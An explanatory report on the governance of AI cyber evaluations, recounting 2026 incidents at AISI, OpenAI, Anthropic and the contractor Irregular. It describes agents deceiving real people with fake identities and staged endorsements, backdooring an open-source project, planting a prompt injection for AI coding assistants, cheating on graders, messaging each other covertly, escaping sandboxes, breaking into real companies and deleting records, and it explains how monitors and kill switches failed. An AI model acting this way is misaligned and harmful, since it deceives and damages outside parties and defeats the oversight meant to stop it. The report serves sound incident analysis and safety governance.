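# Governance of AI cyber evaluations: internet access, incident disclosure and duties to outside parties

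## What is an AI cyber evaluation, and who takes part in one?

An AI cyber evaluation tests how well an AI agent can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser and choosing each step based on the result of the last. The companies that make the most advanced models run these tests, usually before release, and the UK and US governments run their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the results to design the safeguards it releases with a model, as it explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, uses them to grade risk. It rates a model "Critical" if, for instance, the model can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without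 human help.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A model's developer, the company that made it, may test it in-house. Before releasing the model to the public, the developer often also gives access to an external evaluator, an organisation that tests models it did not make. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes a recent case in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026.

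The evaluator then needs something for the agent to attack. The simplest choice is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI used the format widely from early on, as it wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, partly because a computer can score it by checking whether the agent has the flag. But these challenges are much smaller than a real network and lack its defensive monitoring. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) recounts how the institute therefore moved on to building cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for attack exercises. In a typical range, the agent starts with a foothold in the network and must chain one break-in to the next. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate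 network called The Last Ones and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower. Good ranges take a lot of work to make. AISI's hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

The agent then receives a prompt, which gives it a goal and sets the scope of the test, meaning the systems and actions that the people running it have authorised. Anything the agent does outside the scope is an unsanctioned action. Some evaluators have spelled out very little of the scope. In the exercises that later went wrong, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but set no limit on where it could look for the flag. In the July 2026 evaluation covered by its *Incident Report*, AISI did not tell its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training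 needed that instruction. Models have also tried to get around explicit rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI tested did so on tasks with clear rules and a defined path to the solution.

A prompt alone is not enough to keep an agent's actions inside the test, so evaluators run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. AISI builds its sandboxes from virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which separate the agent from the institute's other systems. If the evaluator connects the sandbox to the internet, however, the agent can reach outside parties without escaping the sandbox.

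An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat each task, often across several models. In the tests that AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The July 2026 evaluation compared seven models on two ranges over 122 runs. Evaluators must also decide how long to let an agent work, which they usually measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. AISI caps its short, self-contained tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. It has allowed up to 100 million on ranges, and expects that recent models would do better still with more. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* reports that each doubling of computing effort adds roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau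 so far. Scores therefore depend on the token limit, and a low limit makes a model look weaker than it is.

After the runs, evaluators use the flag to check whether the agent succeeded and the transcript to see how. The transcript records the agent's messages, tool calls and, where available, reasoning. People cannot read all of this by hand, so after its July incident AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading. Evaluators can easily skimp on this review. When Anthropic went back over 141,006 runs in July 2026, it found intrusions into real systems from as early as April that neither it nor its contractor had noticed at the time. Anthropic conceded that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

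### Why evaluators take the safeguards off

Commercial models usually have two layers of protection when they are released to the public. Safety training shapes which requests the model refuses, and the developer adds filters, including cyber classifiers, which block dangerous cyber requests or actions. Evaluators often switch the classifiers off for capability tests, because otherwise they can't tell from the score whether an agent failed because it lacked the skill or because a filter blocked it.

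This matters more because filters are unreliable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said the institute had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested. A government preparing for determined attackers therefore wants to know what a model can do without its filters, as does a developer deciding how strong those filters need to be. In 2024, AISI listed breaking through safeguards among its testing methods. It can now turn the classifiers off because it is a trusted testing partner, an external evaluator to whom a developer gives special access such as early models or disabled safeguards.

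Turning off the classifiers does not remove a model's safety training. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic sometimes uses in tests, is a version without that training. The models in Anthropic's own incidents had been through safety training but ran without classifiers or the usual misuse monitoring. If a safety-trained model attacks an outside party's server, its training either failed or did not take effect, perhaps because the model mistook the server for part of the exercise. The incident is then evidence about the model as well as the test. The same attack by a helpful-only model would reveal much less, because that version was not trained to hold back.

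Evaluators also defend live internet access as realistic, since human attackers look things up and download tools. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access to mirror what an attacker would have. AISI's incident report described open internet access and disabled classifiers as common practice in the field, though Anthropic kept most of its cyber evaluations offline, or meant to, and AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

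The case for giving agents internet access also looks weaker than the case for removing classifiers. Evaluators have to remove classifiers to measure what the unfiltered model can do. But AISI said it opened the connection so that agents could download the tools they needed, which requires much less than full internet access. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, treats both network access and disabled safeguards as signs of higher-risk testing, and it cautions against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone.

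### Who takes part

Developers supply the models and run many of the tests themselves. Among government institutes, AISI has published the most about its methods. It is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was founded in 2023, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced systems. Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI publishes through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The two institutes sometimes test together, as they did for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechInformed reported that they also ran American models for comparison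 with system-level safeguards disabled, so this kind of permissive testing is not limited to the UK.

Both institutes' countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In July 2026 the network completed its first best practice guidance for external evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's contents, which concern good measurement: choosing objectives, making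 results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, keeping logs. The list does not include containing the agent, though the members plan to work on agents next.

Developers also bring in contractors to build test environments and help run them. Anthropic values these partners because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone. One contractor, the security company Irregular, has tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes testing OpenAI's model against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products, which Irregular is disclosing to the parties concerned. A contractor is a supplier to the company whose product it tests, so it is less independent than a state institute. The institute is not fully independent either, because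 it relies on the same companies for early access to models and for disabling their filters.

Nonprofits make up the rest of the field. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete on their own. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and AISI asked METR for an independent review of their incidents.

Unlike all these organisations, an outside party has not chosen to be involved. It is a person or organisation with no part in the test whom an agent's actions reach, such as a company whose website the agent mistakes for its target, or the maintainer of an open source project, who reviews and accepts changes to its code, often unpaid. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security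 evaluations over the summer of 2026. Outside parties have not seen the prompt, cannot stop the run and may not even know that it took place. When Anthropic published its account, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations its models broke into, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### How capable the agents have become

In early 2024, by AISI's figures, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10% of the time. An agent at that level could do only limited damage with internet access. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6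 Sol, failed every time. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. Irregular measured a similar jump on its real-system challenges, where GPT-6 Astra solved 86 out of 226 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Progress of this kind makes the test more dangerous to run, because an agent that strays outside the test can do harm with the same skill the evaluator hopes to measure. AISI has acknowledged that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

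Results from simulated networks may overstate how well agents would do against well-guarded targets. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, and neither of the models that Irregular compared solved any of its "Elite" challenges. But many outside parties are not well guarded. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and services that required no login, and did not need the skills that Zero Energy measures.

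AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and tightened its controls. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work, and in November it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off.

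## What happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026?

AISI regarded its July test as routine. It had built a new cyber range and wanted to compare it with an existing one, so it tested agents based on seven models on the two ranges. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for the software security company Socket, describes the ranges as versions of one exercise called "Doing Life". Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents went outside that exercise and acted against real people and services on the internet. On 4 August, AISI published a blog post and a technical report, numbered INC-2026-07-28-01. Most of what is publicly known about the incident comes from these two documents.

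Each agent worked in a virtual machine with the tools professional security testers use, and could run commands and write code without anyone approving the steps. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 44 used five models that AISI did not name, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

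AISI stressed that the public cannot buy the models in the configurations it tested. For Mythos 5, the version customers get may be closer to the tested one than this suggests. Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, for defensive security work, and iTnews reports that it ships without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart.

### The attack on an open source project

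The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. A Mythos 5 agent searched the public internet for words connected with the exercise's fictional setting, looking for a way into the simulated network. One of the words happened to match the name of a real programmer's project on GitHub, which hosts code for many open source projects. A second coincidence, in network records, led the agent to another programmer. Neither programmer was connected to AISI or the test.

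The agent used these two accidents to plan a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust and install. It would add malicious code to the project, wait for a machine inside the range to install the next update, and so gain access to the range. The agent was mistaken, because the project had no connection with the range. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the code, once accepted, would still have compromised anyone working on the project and later anyone who downloaded the finished program.

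The agent researched the project's maintainers, opened GitHub accounts under false identities and submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The change included a working bug fix to disguise the malicious code. When a GitHub user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and used a second account to pose as an ordinary user who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced extracts from the technical report on his blog, includes a summary of the model's reasoning, according to which the agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would look unconnected. The first account then thanked the second for its independent check. During the run, the agent tried three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one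 after people in the discussion objected to it.

The agent also contacted people directly, sending emails and five file transfers under invented names. Two of the transfers carried malicious code, and the rest urged the maintainer to accept the change and release it. The agent also planted a prompt injection, which is text written so that an AI system reading it will treat it as an instruction. It was aimed at any AI coding assistant that the maintainers or other programmers might use to read the project's discussions, and it instructed the assistant to fetch and run the agent's code.

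AISI said in the technical report that it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person. It is unclear whether the model understood that the person was real. In one passage that iTnews quotes, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it kept treating the maintainers as part of the exercise. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed. In October, its researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) argued in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that the model had reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it carry on.

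### Agents that found each other's accounts

The remaining actions came from other runs, several of which were connected. One Mythos 5 agent left the credentials for a GitHub account in a public place. Agents in other runs found them, took over the account and used a shared project page to leave working instructions for one another. Accounts differ on why the first agent exposed the credentials. iTnews reports that it leaked them so that other agents could use them. Gooding writes that it published them so that its own attack code could communicate through GitHub, and that the other agents came across them. AISI's blog post confirms that an agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and told them how to reuse what it had left behind. AISI had kept the runs apart on its own machines, but the agents could communicate across runs because they all had access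 to the public internet.

During the run that exposed the credentials, the agent's code also ran in at least 53 of the isolated containers that GitHub uses to automatically check the outside software a project depends on. AISI found no sign that the code escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's underlying systems. GitHub later suspended the account, and Mythos 5 appealed, posing as a human.

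GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in a single run. In the first, OpenAI says, it used a GitHub credential that "another lab's agent" had left in public to check whether a machine inside the range was contacting GitHub or another update service. It also tried to get round account-recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside network providers. In the second, it made a server in its own test environment reachable from the public internet. The server targeted a known weakness in the range's machine, but the attack failed because of a technical mismatch. iTnews adds that the model opened accounts with six providers and got past four CAPTCHAs. Four of the Mythos 5 runs exposed attack tools to the internet in a similar way. In these descriptions, GPT-5.6 Sol misused real services but did not write to a real person.

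### One hour to contain, days to notice

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. They declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and shut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

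That is a quick response, but the hour is counted from the alert. AISI dates the start of the activity to 25 July (the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* puts it a day later), so between two and three and a half days passed before anyone at the institute noticed. In the worst run, an agent had time to argue with strangers in public, rework its code twice and mount an email campaign.

The alert also depended partly on luck. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch an evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring caught the traffic because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The Hacker News reports that the agent failed GitHub's bot check when it tried to register accounts over Tor, then switched to a route on which no check appeared. If the agent had started with that route, the monitoring might well have flagged nothing, because AISI had allowed the agents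 to use the internet.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages, or about 1,745 per run. It also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed. The July runs were about seventeen times as long as these older transcripts, which averaged about 100 messages each. The extra length gave the agents much more opportunity to stray from their task and made it much less likely that a person would follow a run as it happened.

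### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in one run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's. Anthropic gave the same figure, nine out of 43, in its own October analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
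|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five unnamed models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

On these figures, a Mythos 5 run was about seven times as likely to go out of scope as a GPT-5.6 Sol run. That ratio and the two percentages apply only to this test.

One reason is the small number of runs. If each run were an independent trial, nine out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35% (a 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method), and one out of 35 with a rate from under 1% to about 15%. The clean record of the five unnamed models is even weaker evidence, because they had only about nine runs each on average. A model that strays in one run out of ten would get through nine runs without straying 39% of the time.

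The small number of runs makes the percentages less reliable, but the bigger problem is that the runs were not independent. Agents found accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left, so one bad run made it easier for later runs to go wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's only bad run involved a credential that Mythos 5, another company's agent, had exposed. Without that Mythos 5 run, GPT-5.6 Sol's count might have been lower. AISI warned against reading the 19 actions as 19 incidents, because they formed a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort.

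All 122 runs used two ranges from the same exercise, and some had a faulty prompt. The resulting rates describe these models on this exercise with these errors, and can't be applied to other cyber evaluations or to ordinary use. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. The Hacker News calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate" because the technical report does not establish that AISI tested the two models under matching conditions. The blog post gives the number of runs for each model, so readers can calculate each model's rate, but the objection to comparing those rates still stands.

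The numbers show only that the behaviour is possible and that it occurred in more than one run and in models from more than one company.

### Why it happened, by AISI's account

According to AISI, the agents were trying to solve the range, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The task was hard, and Mythos 5 kept looking for a way through after the obvious routes had failed. AISI had also accidentally made the task harder, because in a number of runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope. Gooding reports that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt had ruled out the system through which AISI meant the agents to enter. An agent that believed the prompt could give up or look elsewhere.

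AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but it doesn't attribute all the out-of-scope behaviour to the faulty prompt. In some runs, an agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and still went out of scope.

The other causes AISI lists concern the conditions in which the agents ran. The internet connection was open, AISI had no purpose-built monitoring in place, and it had not told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits. Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, counts five possible contributing factors in the 35-page technical report and mentions the disabled safeguards when discussing them.

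These causes explain different parts of the incident. None of the 19 actions could have happened without internet access. But AISI had opened the connection for the whole exercise, and 112 of the 122 runs stayed within scope, including 34 of the 43 with Mythos 5. Open access therefore made the incident possible, but not likely in any given run. The instruction about internet use was also missing throughout the exercise, and most agents kept to the task without it. The lack of dedicated monitoring explains why the activity went on for days, but not why it began. Of the causes listed, only the faulty prompt varied from run to run, and it fits the two worst cases. Measuring its effect would require comparing how often agents strayed with the faulty prompt and with the correct one.

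Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open connection and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets, while AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. The two views are compatible, because an evaluator that gives a hacking agent open internet access should expect that it may touch a real system, but a day and a half of invented identities and staged endorsements was much harder to foresee. That is the part of the incident that raises questions about the model as well as the test.

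### Why this was not a sandbox escape

Some press coverage described the agents as having broken out. The title of Constantin (2026), *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, uses "escaped" for both AISI's agents and OpenAI's. The AI Incident Database lists a Washington Post article about AI models "breaking out of their cages" under the AISI incident, although the article opens with a different case at OpenAI.

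In a sandbox escape, an agent gets through the barrier meant to contain it. No agent got out of AISI's virtual machines into the institute's other systems, and AISI found that none had tried. The extracts of the technical report that Willison published describe internet access as a deliberate part of the configuration and "not due to sandbox escape". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that AISI's decision was deliberate and contrasts it with the company's own July incidents, in which Claude reached the internet because a contractor's test environment was misconfigured. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, also correctly reported that AISI had allowed the access deliberately.

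"Escaped their tests" is defensible in the sense that the agents went beyond the tests' scope. Most readers, though, will take it to mean that the agents broke out of AISI's virtual machines, and the incident provides no evidence on whether Mythos 5 can do that. The distinction matters for the remedy. Stronger isolation between the agents and AISI's own systems would not have protected the maintainers, but a narrower internet connection could have, as could someone watching the runs with the power to stop them.

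Reports that covered AISI's test together with another case have also caused confusion. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) opens by saying that the models sometimes succeeded in compromising outside systems. The clear success in that article is a break-in at a real website during a test that Irregular ran for OpenAI, while the most serious attempts in AISI's test failed.

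### What limited the damage

People stopped the supply-chain attack. The GitHub user who raised the alarm was a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He had no part in the test. He was suspicious of the code, so he opened it in an isolated container. The agent briefly gained control of the container but could not retrieve credentials or get any further. He warned the maintainer, who closed the pull request despite the second account's assurances.

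GitHub's precautions also helped. The platform holds back automated checks on code from first-time contributors, and the security firm Red Sky Alliance says that pause gave the reviewer his chance to catch the malware. In its blog post, AISI credits human review and good security practice more broadly. It also concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

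In August, AISI wrote that its investigations had "not evidenced" any real-world harm, but acknowledged that some actions had had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances. By 23 October, AISI (2026) was stating without qualification that the incident had caused no real-world harm, while still calling it serious. The August wording fits the published evidence better, because AISI could not establish whether the people who received the agent's file transfers ever opened them.

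## How did tests by companies and contractors reach real organisations?

AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose. In most of the tests that went wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, the companies intended their agents to work offline, but the agents reached real organisations anyway. Sometimes an agent broke through the barrier meant to keep it offline. In other cases, a contractor's test environment had an internet connection that nobody running the test knew about. Nearly everything public about these cases comes from the companies' own reports, and both companies later revised parts of their initial accounts.

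### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been running an internal cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a given piece of software and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters and kept the agents in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

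An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had told the agents to attack the software named in each task. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, as OpenAI noted in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

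The agents went to Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might store solutions to ExploitGym, and many of them were stuck. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work separately, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another on one of its internal services, so one agent's discovery could help all the others. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among those 198.

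The break-in could not have raised the agents' scores. OpenAI found that most of them already had the correct flag, which they had obtained by cheating. Some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the flag, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

Over several days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. One agent also took control of part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that the models had also used four accounts on four publicly available services, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. From 13 July, agents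 also attacked OpenAI's own network and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster.

Hugging Face noticed the activity before OpenAI did. OpenAI's statement of 21 July said its own security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true but incomplete. According to the timeline OpenAI published in August, the alert that started its investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Staff connected the two events on 20 July.

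OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, during training, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy agent activity disabled the internal service the agents were using for messages. The security team blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed. The leaders handling that response did not know that the agents had built a message system there, or understand what that meant. By 8 July the agents were online again.

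OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors, as of late August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By late August OpenAI had spent a month studying the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitors available in July would have worked.

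### Three break-ins from Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day had identified three incidents among the 141,006 runs it reviewed. All three occurred during capture-the-flag challenges in environments built by its contractor Irregular. The environments had internet access, although the prompts told Claude they did not. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

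In Anthropic's July assessment, the incident with the most serious effects involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data from the company's working systems. When Anthropic reassessed the incident in September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had not mentioned the deletions in July. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was a legitimate target because the name matched and the exercise's network could reach it.

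Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident in a single run. A document in the exercise contained instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a software package from PyPI, the public registry for Python programs. The package did not exist, and Claude decided to create it, fill it with malicious code and wait for the fictional company to install it. Most of its effort went into opening a registry account, which took well over a thousand actions. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter the company's database.

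Anthropic now believes that all 15 infected systems belonged to security vendors who were deliberately installing new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. The July report did little to correct the impression that the systems belonged to unsuspecting victims. If Anthropic is right, the harm was smaller than it first appeared, but the action was no safer, because the package was public and Claude had no control over who installed it. Claude was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time.

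The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It worked on its assigned target as intended until the environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model had no way to report the fault and stop. It scanned roughly 9,000 addresses looking for the target and mistook the machines it found for other contestants' targets. In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had compromised one company's internet-facing application. According to the broader September account, the model also broke into neighbouring machines and their cloud accounts, downloaded files and planted a script for remote control. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.

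### Why nobody noticed

These runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, yet none set off an alarm, partly because of how Anthropic checked its evaluations. It watched some high-risk tests live, but acknowledged in August that it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works poorly for events this rare. The three incidents comprised six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would probably have missed all six.

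The other part is the faulty connection. Anthropic calls all the incidents "misconfiguration", but it describes three different routes to the internet. Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection. The research model reached the internet by sending traffic through the target machines, which were online. Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the task. Testing whether the agent's own machine could open an outside website might therefore have caught the Opus 4.7 problem but missed the other two. Anthropic concluded that somebody should have validated every path to the internet before the tests began.

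### The OpenAI test at Irregular

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in a test of OpenAI's models. The timing suggests that Anthropic's discovery prompted Irregular to look, although OpenAI did not say so in the account it published on 4 August.

An incident involving OpenAI's models closely resembles the Opus 4.7 case. Irregular gave the models a capture-the-flag challenge and told them they had no internet access, but the environment was online by mistake. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data when OpenAI published, but its audit was still under way.

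The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents occurred in the same testing environment. OpenAI reported that Irregular had told it of related incidents involving other labs "from the same testing environment". The incidents also involved the same kind of mistake, an unintended internet connection combined with an invented name that belonged to somebody real. The two companies' statements do not show whether the exact flaw or the website was the same. Anthropic's incidents alone involved several routes to the internet, OpenAI did not describe the route its model took, and neither company named the website. Irregular may have given both companies' models the same challenge, in which case one organisation may have been attacked twice, but the statements do not establish this.

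An error by one contractor affected tests of models from two competing developers. Neither developer could have discovered the full extent of the problem from its own transcripts.

### The fourth Anthropic incident

In September, Anthropic disclosed another break-in, which SecurityWeek and other outlets reported. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January 2026, three months before the earliest incident announced in July. Anthropic has confirmed that the same partner built the environments for all four incidents. Irregular's environments had therefore been reaching the internet by mistake for about six months before anyone noticed.

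According to Anthropic, it found the January incident before it scanned about 481 million transcripts. For its July review, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR's review, scanned them and found the incident. Anthropic then scanned the 481 million transcripts to check whether it had missed anything else. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) credits a wider scan with the discovery, which could be mistaken for this later scan.

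Fewer details are available about the January case. According to OffSeq's summary of the SecurityWeek report, the model obtained credentials, gained administrator access to a third party's system, changed settings and read personal information. It had tried to abandon the task when it could not reach its target. Anthropic also says the model broke in after being unable to abort. In its preliminary assessment, the company does not consider this incident more severe than the other three, but it has not studied it as closely.

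The larger scan covered training runs and many unrelated tests as well as cyber evaluations. An initial pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

The scan is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records contain no fifth break-in of this size. It recovered every case that Anthropic already knew about. Still, the wording does not rule out lesser incidents, and a transcript with no visible trace of internet access would not have reached the second stage. Using a model as the reviewer also calls for some caution. When Anthropic tried a separate set of monitors on the incidents, the Mythos 5 transcript misled them because they too accepted the model's repeated assertions that it was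 in a simulation.

### OpenAI's training run in September

In the last of these cases, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model was doing a search task as part of its training, not a cyber evaluation. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had routed the model's web traffic to an offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the network filtering, got onto the live internet and reached a public chatbot service.

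Using a chatbot that is open to the public is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers. The case is important because it came after OpenAI had spent the two months since the Hugging Face incident strengthening its controls. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that the upgrades had proved insufficient.

OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the first assumption turned out to be false. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown, which neither assumption covered, failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI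 pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this a failed kill switch.

OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work on its most capable models. It later resumed frontier training with internet access barred, KSL reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

These disclosures probably do not cover every incident, at least for OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 7 September that a large group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled the run-up to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

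### Three kinds of failure

The table separates the cases by what went wrong with the agent's isolation, and includes AISI's July test for comparison.

| Failure | Case | Who ran the test | What the model had been told | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation defeated | Break-in at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | To attack a given piece of software and retrieve a flag | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring |
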